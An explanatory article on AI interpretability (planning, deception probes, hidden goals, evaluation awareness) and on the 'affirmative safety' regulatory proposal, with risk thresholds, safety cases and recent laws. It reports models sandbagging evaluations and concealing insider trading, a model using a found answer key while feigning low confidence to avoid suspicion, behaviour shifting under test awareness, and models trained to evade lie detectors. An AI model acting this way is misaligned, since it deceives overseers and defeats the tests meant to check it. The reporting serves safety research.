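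How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models plan a short way ahead for text that follows local grammar and further ahead when finding paths. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that planning weakens sharply with distance but strengthens as the model produces more text. An overseer would therefore have to verify myopia for each kind of task. None of the models tested is close to the leading systems of late 2026.

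Hanna and Ameisen offer a hypothesis close to Murphy and Kinniment's. Ordinary training supplies the correct next word even after the model has made a mistake, so poor planning is penalized little. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own output, mistakes included, which may create more pressure to plan. So far the evidence for an effect of fine-tuning is modest. Nainani and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved Gemma's planning on programming problems, but that the base model already planned. None of these experiments measured whether a model would give up accuracy on one token to gain it on another, which is what Murphy and Kinniment set out to test.

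### Deception probes and rare lies

Researchers have also used probes to build a first version of Murphy's lie detector. In *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, they trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using simple examples, such as instructions to be honest or deceptive. They tested the probes in more realistic situations, including ones where the model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The best probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary, unrelated chat.

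Murphy commented that the method's accuracy was "basically 96-99%" and called this a great start, but noted that more sophisticated deception would be harder to detect. His range resembles the paper's main score, an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Accuracy, the share of responses that the probe classifies correctly, is a different measure that depends on the threshold and on how common lies are.

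In a hypothetical example, a model gives 1,000,000 answers, 100 of them lies, and a detector catches 99% of the lies but wrongly flags 1% of the honest answers.

| | Answers | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 100 | 99 |
| Honest answers | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Fewer than one alert in 100 points to a real lie, and the detector still misses one lie. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. A detector this good could still help choose which answers people should check, but Murphy's debate requires a perfect one.

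The false alarm rate could also be higher in practice, because the researchers set it using chats unrelated to deception. The probe sometimes fired on honest confessions of earlier deception, and they suspected that it partly detected text about deception instead of deception itself. GPT-4o did about as well by reading the transcripts. One commenter took this to mean that the probes were not revealing anything hidden, though doing so was the main reason to want them. The researchers called for harder tests where the transcript doesn't reveal the deception, and judged the current performance insufficient as a robust defense.

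In 2022, Murphy also suggested training a model until it always passed the lie detector. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains that if lying still earns reward, this training can move the pattern the probe looks for to another part of the network, so the model passes the test and goes on lying. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* lists models trained to evade detection among the hard cases for lie detectors.

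### Hidden goals and awareness of tests

Researchers can test tools for reading goals with an audit in which one team trains a hidden objective into a model and another tries to find it. A success shows that the tools can find a deliberately planted goal. Murphy's scenario concerns goals that arise in training without anyone choosing them, so auditors would have no known answer to check against. Tracing a goal through a network is also harder than tracing a rhyme, because a goal may influence everything a model writes without producing any single word that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a broader action, such as a refusal, but note that little research has tried this.

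Anthropic has had some success in reading models' short-term intentions. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found an answer key during a test. Researchers used an activation verbalizer, a second AI trained to put a model's internal activity into words. Its output indicated that Mythos intended to give the right answer with low confidence because high confidence would look suspicious. Mythos's behavior matched this reading, which is encouraging, but the reading was of a plan for one answer, not an ultimate goal, and verbalizers tend to produce guesses when they lack the information.

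For the same model, Anthropic built a probe for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This is close to Murphy's seventh breakthrough, finding what a model believes about training and deployment. The probe indicated evaluation awareness in Mythos 8% to 17% of the time. Suppressing the relevant activity made the model modestly more likely to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation.

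These results show that the awareness affected behavior, so some of the model's good conduct in tests would probably not have carried over to real use. They can't show how much, because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, nobody knows whether the suppression removed 1% of the awareness or all of it. Such edits can also go wrong. When Anthropic blocked features for security risks and unsafe code in another experiment on Mythos, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using those features to recognize actions it should avoid.

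### Beliefs about observations and models of humans

Two of the seven breakthroughs have no substantial experimental record, and one of these is locating a model's beliefs about what it has observed. Anthropic has done one small part of this by editing a model's unspoken thoughts. When Claude is asked for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, it represents "France" internally before it answers. Researchers replaced this with "China", and the answer changed to match. These researchers knew which thought to edit, but Murphy's overseer would have to search a vast number of possible beliefs without knowing which one was dangerous.

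The other is detecting whether a model represents humans. Astral Codex Ten reports that language models seem to represent other people's emotions separately from their own. If so, a yes-or-no detector would probably give a positive result for any chatbot, and would be useful only for systems that developers had deliberately kept away from human text.

### How much of a model researchers can explain

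Full understanding remains far off. Nainani and colleagues needed 20,000 to 30,000 internal elements to explain a single predicted token in Gemma-2-2B, even though their standard required recovering only 60% of the model's original output.

Much of the hope for fuller explanations came from sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activity into features that are each meant to represent one concept. According to Astral Codex Ten, excitement about them in 2023 turned to confusion over the next two years. Different teams mapped the same model differently, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to seemingly unrelated text.

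In 2022 Murphy hoped that networks might share many circuits, so that researchers could reuse what they learned from one on the next. His plan for a lie detector relied on a similar hope. He returned to the idea in May 2025 after reading *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, in which Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and colleagues (2025) translated text embeddings from one model's format to another's without any matched examples. Text embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a document's content. Murphy asked in *Does the universal geometry of embeddings paper have big implications for interpretability?* whether this result meant that all language models share a structure that would help people understand them.

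One commenter pointed out that the result covers embeddings of documents, not the activity inside a language model, but expected the activity inside similar models to show the same pattern and urged someone to test this. If it did, researchers could find a circuit in one model and look for its counterpart in others, or identify concepts that one model has and another lacks. Another commenter was more doubtful, because embeddings also carry clues unrelated to meaning, such as how often each word appears, and a translation method could work fairly well using those alone.

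## Affirmative safety: making developers show that their systems are safe

A regulator deciding whether to allow a new AI system can't wait for the tools in Murphy's seven scenarios. In April 2024, Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer, David Krueger, Emily Dardaman, Siméon Campos and Murphy argued in *Affirmative safety* that a company should not develop or deploy high-risk AI until it has presented positive evidence that its activities keep certain risks below set limits. Their proposal reverses the easier default of testing a system and allowing it if nobody finds anything wrong.

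Under their proposal, a regulator names the risks and sets a threshold for each, the highest probability of that harm it will accept. The developer submits evidence that it stays below every threshold, and the regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough. Putting the burden of proof on the developer matters most when there is little evidence, because a system that nobody understands then has to wait, whereas it would go ahead if the regulator had to prove danger.

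The precedent is nuclear power, where the standard is that an accident should damage a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years. As examples of possible thresholds for AI, Wasil and colleagues suggested 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock.

Wasil and colleagues contrasted this with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework is voluntary and doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, though it does state that development should stop when a system poses unacceptable risks. They strongly agreed, but wanted a regulator to decide whether the risks are unacceptable. Their rule would cover only advanced, high-risk systems, while NIST's guidance also applies to small and low-impact ones.

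Murphy had also worked on the voluntary approach. In November 2023 he and five co-authors, led by Anthony Barrett, published a Berkeley profile that applies the NIST framework to general-purpose AI systems. Version 1.1 followed in January 2025. The two projects are compatible, since a regulator could use the profile's methods for finding and describing risks and add the limits that NIST left out.

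### The evidence a developer would submit

Behavioral evidence concerns what a model does. One way to collect it is a sandwiching experiment, which tests whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. The model is more capable than the non-experts who supervise it but less capable than the experts who check the results afterward. If the non-experts reliably get good work out of the model, people may also be able to supervise a model that outperforms everyone. This is an extrapolation, because no experts would be able to check that model's work.

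Cognitive evidence comes from a model's internals. If several models produce identical outputs but some are honest and others deceptive, a team that can sort them correctly has found something no behavioral test could reveal. This is a demanding standard, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that interpretability had not yet meaningfully strengthened any argument that a system is safe. The later deception probes don't meet the standard either, since GPT-4o did about as well by reading the transcripts.

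Developmental evidence concerns how a company built the model. The most ambitious version is a "safe-by-design" method with mathematical guarantees. Researchers might prove that a training process always produces models with a certain property, that hardware meets a security requirement, or that a piece of AI-written code is safe to run even if nobody fully understands it. Wasil and colleagues expected that such a method might take more time or money than ordinary deep learning, so governments might have to require it for models above some level of capability. However, a proof covers only a property that someone has stated mathematically, and a property like "will not help anyone build a weapon" is very hard to state that way.

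The last kind of evidence is operational, and this part of the proposal borrows most directly from existing practice. A developer would show that its model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, would be hard to steal. It might also have to pass a review of its safety culture. The International Atomic Energy Agency already conducts such reviews at nuclear plants, where experts observe procedures, interview and survey staff, and examine past decisions. For emergencies, Wasil and colleagues started from an OpenAI policy that lets safety researchers fast-track a warning to the company's leaders. They suggested that companies also notify government officials, who should have a "kill switch" to halt a dangerous experiment.

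Operational evidence is the easiest of the four to produce, but it's hard to convert into a probability. For example, nobody knows whether a good score for safety culture cuts the risk of a catastrophe by 50% or 1%.

### What the thresholds leave out

The illustrative thresholds give a probability without a time period or a unit of exposure. The nuclear standard includes both because it is expressed in years of a reactor's operation. The American aircraft standard, which Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) cite as a model in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, also includes both. It allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,155 years of continuous flight.

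The omission makes a large difference. Suppose the limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to each model, and companies release 1,000 models over ten years, all exactly at the limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1%. If the limit instead applies to the whole industry each year, the chance over ten years is about 0.01%, a hundred times lower. For economic shocks, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 per model, the chance of at least one across the 1,000 releases would be about 63%.

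Testing alone is also a weak way to show that a system meets limits this low. Suppose a developer runs *n* independent trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. If one trial fails, the second figure rises to about 474,000.

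The trials must also resemble real use. A model that recognizes tests, or that waits for a signal such as the factors of RSA-2048, could pass all 300,000 trials. It is unclear what would count as a trial, because whether a catastrophe happens depends on a whole deployment, with all its users and attackers, and nobody can run 300,000 deployments.

Engineers in other industries get around this problem by dividing an accident into steps, and Campos and colleagues recommend the same for AI. Event trees follow the consequences of a first fault forward, and fault trees work backward from a disaster to the faults that could cause it. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent safeguards to fail, each with a chance of at most 1 in 50. The combined chance is then at most 1 in 125,000, and about 150 trials without a failure would support the 1 in 50 figure for each safeguard. But a deceptive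 model trying to get past all three might make them fail together, and the combined chance could then be close to 1 in 50.

### How far the limits are from current estimates

Murphy's own estimates of the danger are many times higher than these thresholds. On 2 May 2023, he gave estimates from under 20% to perhaps 90%, depending on who builds AGI. He was replying to Greg Colbourn (2023), *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, which asked people who expected AGI to go well to explain why.

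Colbourn asked how the labs would get from their current methods to reliable alignment. Murphy answered the next day that researchers training a system close to AGI may see opportunities that nobody can see from a distance, so he was sympathetic to Anthropic's empirical approach. He also took comfort that leading labs employed people who worried about the worst risks. Colbourn called this a "reckless gamble" by companies with a strong profit motive, and pointed out that they could avoid the danger by not building such systems.

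Murphy considered a 1% chance of extinction unacceptable. That is 1,000 times the threshold he and his co-authors later suggested for loss of control, and 20% is 20,000 times the threshold. The comparison is rough because his estimates are for the arrival of AGI as a whole, while the threshold applies to one developer's actions.

Published estimates of the risk from AI still vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives 99.99% for the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% for Elon Musk, 10% to 25% for Dario Amodei and 10% to 20% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, considers any figure a wild guess but thinks the danger is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these people mean extinction, and others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. A regulator who started from Hinton's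 lower figure would need evidence strong enough to reduce 10% to 0.001%, while one who started from LeCun's view might need very little evidence.

### Related work on safety cases

Safety cases are much older than the proposal. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces their formal introduction to the UK and describes their use in cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers in these fields start writing the safety case when development begins and keep it up to date until they retire the system, so a developer that writes one only before release does less than the method requires.

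A month before the affirmative safety paper, two of its authors, Clymer and Krueger, had helped apply the method to advanced AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four types. A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. Wasil and colleagues cite this work, and their own contribution is mainly a rule for who must make the argument and who sets the standard.

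The clearest sign of the paper's influence is in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), which cites it in a section recommending "an affirmative safety regime". Murphy is the third of the five authors, so the citation is more a continuation of his work than an outside endorsement. He and his co-authors argue that industry can't set risk limits alone, and report a survey in which 51% to 78% of experts wanted third parties to set them. They also suggest that such a regime could encourage companies to release models in phases, which would make oversight easier.

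Their recommended thresholds are very different from the 2024 ones. The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for example, doesn't include a probability. A model crosses it if it is "substantially more useful" than sources such as the scientific literature for planning or carrying out an attack. Raman and colleagues would also like to use likelihoods, but found that estimates for rare catastrophes span such a broad range that they may not give a clear threshold. They chose "good, not perfect" limits with a margin of safety. For models whose weights anyone can download, this might mean setting the limit halfway to human expert level. If the uncertainty range of a test result overlaps the threshold, they want the developer to run a larger test.

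This version is easier to apply, because testers can measure how much a model helps people with a task. But a regulator can't tell from a capability threshold how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place. For example, two models could be capable of giving an attacker the same help, but that help could be much harder to get from one than from the other.

Campos also returned to the subject in a 2025 framework, written with a different group, which reaches a similar position to the affirmative safety paper but does not cite it. Campos and colleagues hold that regulators should ideally set society's tolerance for risk, and they express it per unit of time, which the earlier table did not. One of their examples is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They then turn the tolerance into pairs of measurements. In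 a fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a hacking benchmark may be developed further only under a level of security that keeps the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% per year. They concede that current methods can't rigorously establish the link between such measurements and the level of risk.

Other work is consistent with the proposal but shows no sign of being based on it. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the International AI Safety Report defines a safety case as showing that a product stays within "maximum risk thresholds set by the regulator". This is nearly the same rule as the proposal's, but both drew on industries where it is standard practice. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) considers an AI assistant that could help someone cause harm. The developer can't argue that the model lacks the ability, so it argues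 that safeguards reduce the risk to the level posed by a less capable model without safeguards. The first step is to turn labels for risk levels into numbers.

### Proof first or early release

A developer may have no way to supply the evidence. Campos and colleagues wrote that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a method that could give high assurance about a large language model with dangerous capabilities. Their framework requires developers to pause development if they can't reach the necessary level of control. With limits as low as 1 in 100,000, affirmative safety would therefore effectively ban the most capable systems until researchers found better methods.

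Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues against waiting until AI risk can be quantified. Nuclear regulators can put numbers on risk because they assess a limited set of accidents that damage a reactor's core. AI raises a much wider and vaguer set of concerns, most of them about systems that don't exist yet. To estimate the risk of AI-assisted weapons, for instance, one would need to know which weapons, which attackers and how much help, and there may be no solid answers until dangerous systems exist. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) likewise finds that methods for assessing AI risk are too new for good quantitative analysis.

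Karnofsky thinks mature risk management could take decades, and he opposes delaying either AI or all rules until then. He wants companies to develop safety policies the way they develop products, by releasing an early version, finding its faults and improving it. His main example is the if-then commitment, in which a company promises certain protections if its models reach a certain capability. He acknowledges that these commitments are often vague and poorly justified, but thinks critics should ask how often companies revise them rather than hold them to an absolute standard of rigor. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

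His point about evidence poses a problem for a rule that applies before development begins. Campos and colleagues offer the partial answer that developers can model the risks and prepare safeguards before the final training run, predict a model's capabilities from trends in smaller models, and measure those capabilities during training. A regulator could review the case at each stage instead of demanding all the evidence at the start.

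Karnofsky's analogy with products is weaker. A company can fix a faulty app after its users complain, because the early failures are visible and small. The thresholds of 1 in 100,000 are for harms that might leave no chance to fix the system afterwards. Iteration is a reasonable way to improve tests and security, but it doesn't justify accepting a high chance of catastrophe in the meantime. Much depends on whether other developers would also stop, because by Murphy's own estimates a ban that held back only the cautious ones could make things worse.

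### What laws and companies require

Karnofsky doubted that governments could revise laws as quickly as companies revise policies. He suggested, among other things, making companies publish their risk management practices, perhaps with outside audits, and leaving the details to them. American state laws have roughly followed this approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to add annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois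 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

These duties give outsiders more to examine. But a developer can fulfill all of them without convincing any regulator that its risks are below a limit, so the duties do not shift the burden of proof.

The European Union gives its regulator more power. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before release, so it is up to the Commission to act. An earlier draft of the EU's code of practice, quoted by Raman and colleagues, came closer to affirmative safety. It called for developers to state the conditions under which they would not proceed because they could not keep risk below an unacceptable level.

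Among company policies, Anthropic's came closest to the language of the 2024 proposal. Anthropic promised to make an "affirmative case" once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The case would identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the policy 10% for evidence that its assurance methods would be sufficient, because the policy described no process for collecting such evidence. The graders suggested testing the safeguards on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

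Anthropic would also have decided for itself what counted as acceptable, a judgment that Wasil and colleagues wanted a regulator to make. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's November report on a statement by Anthropic's critics, so a failed case might no longer oblige it to stop.
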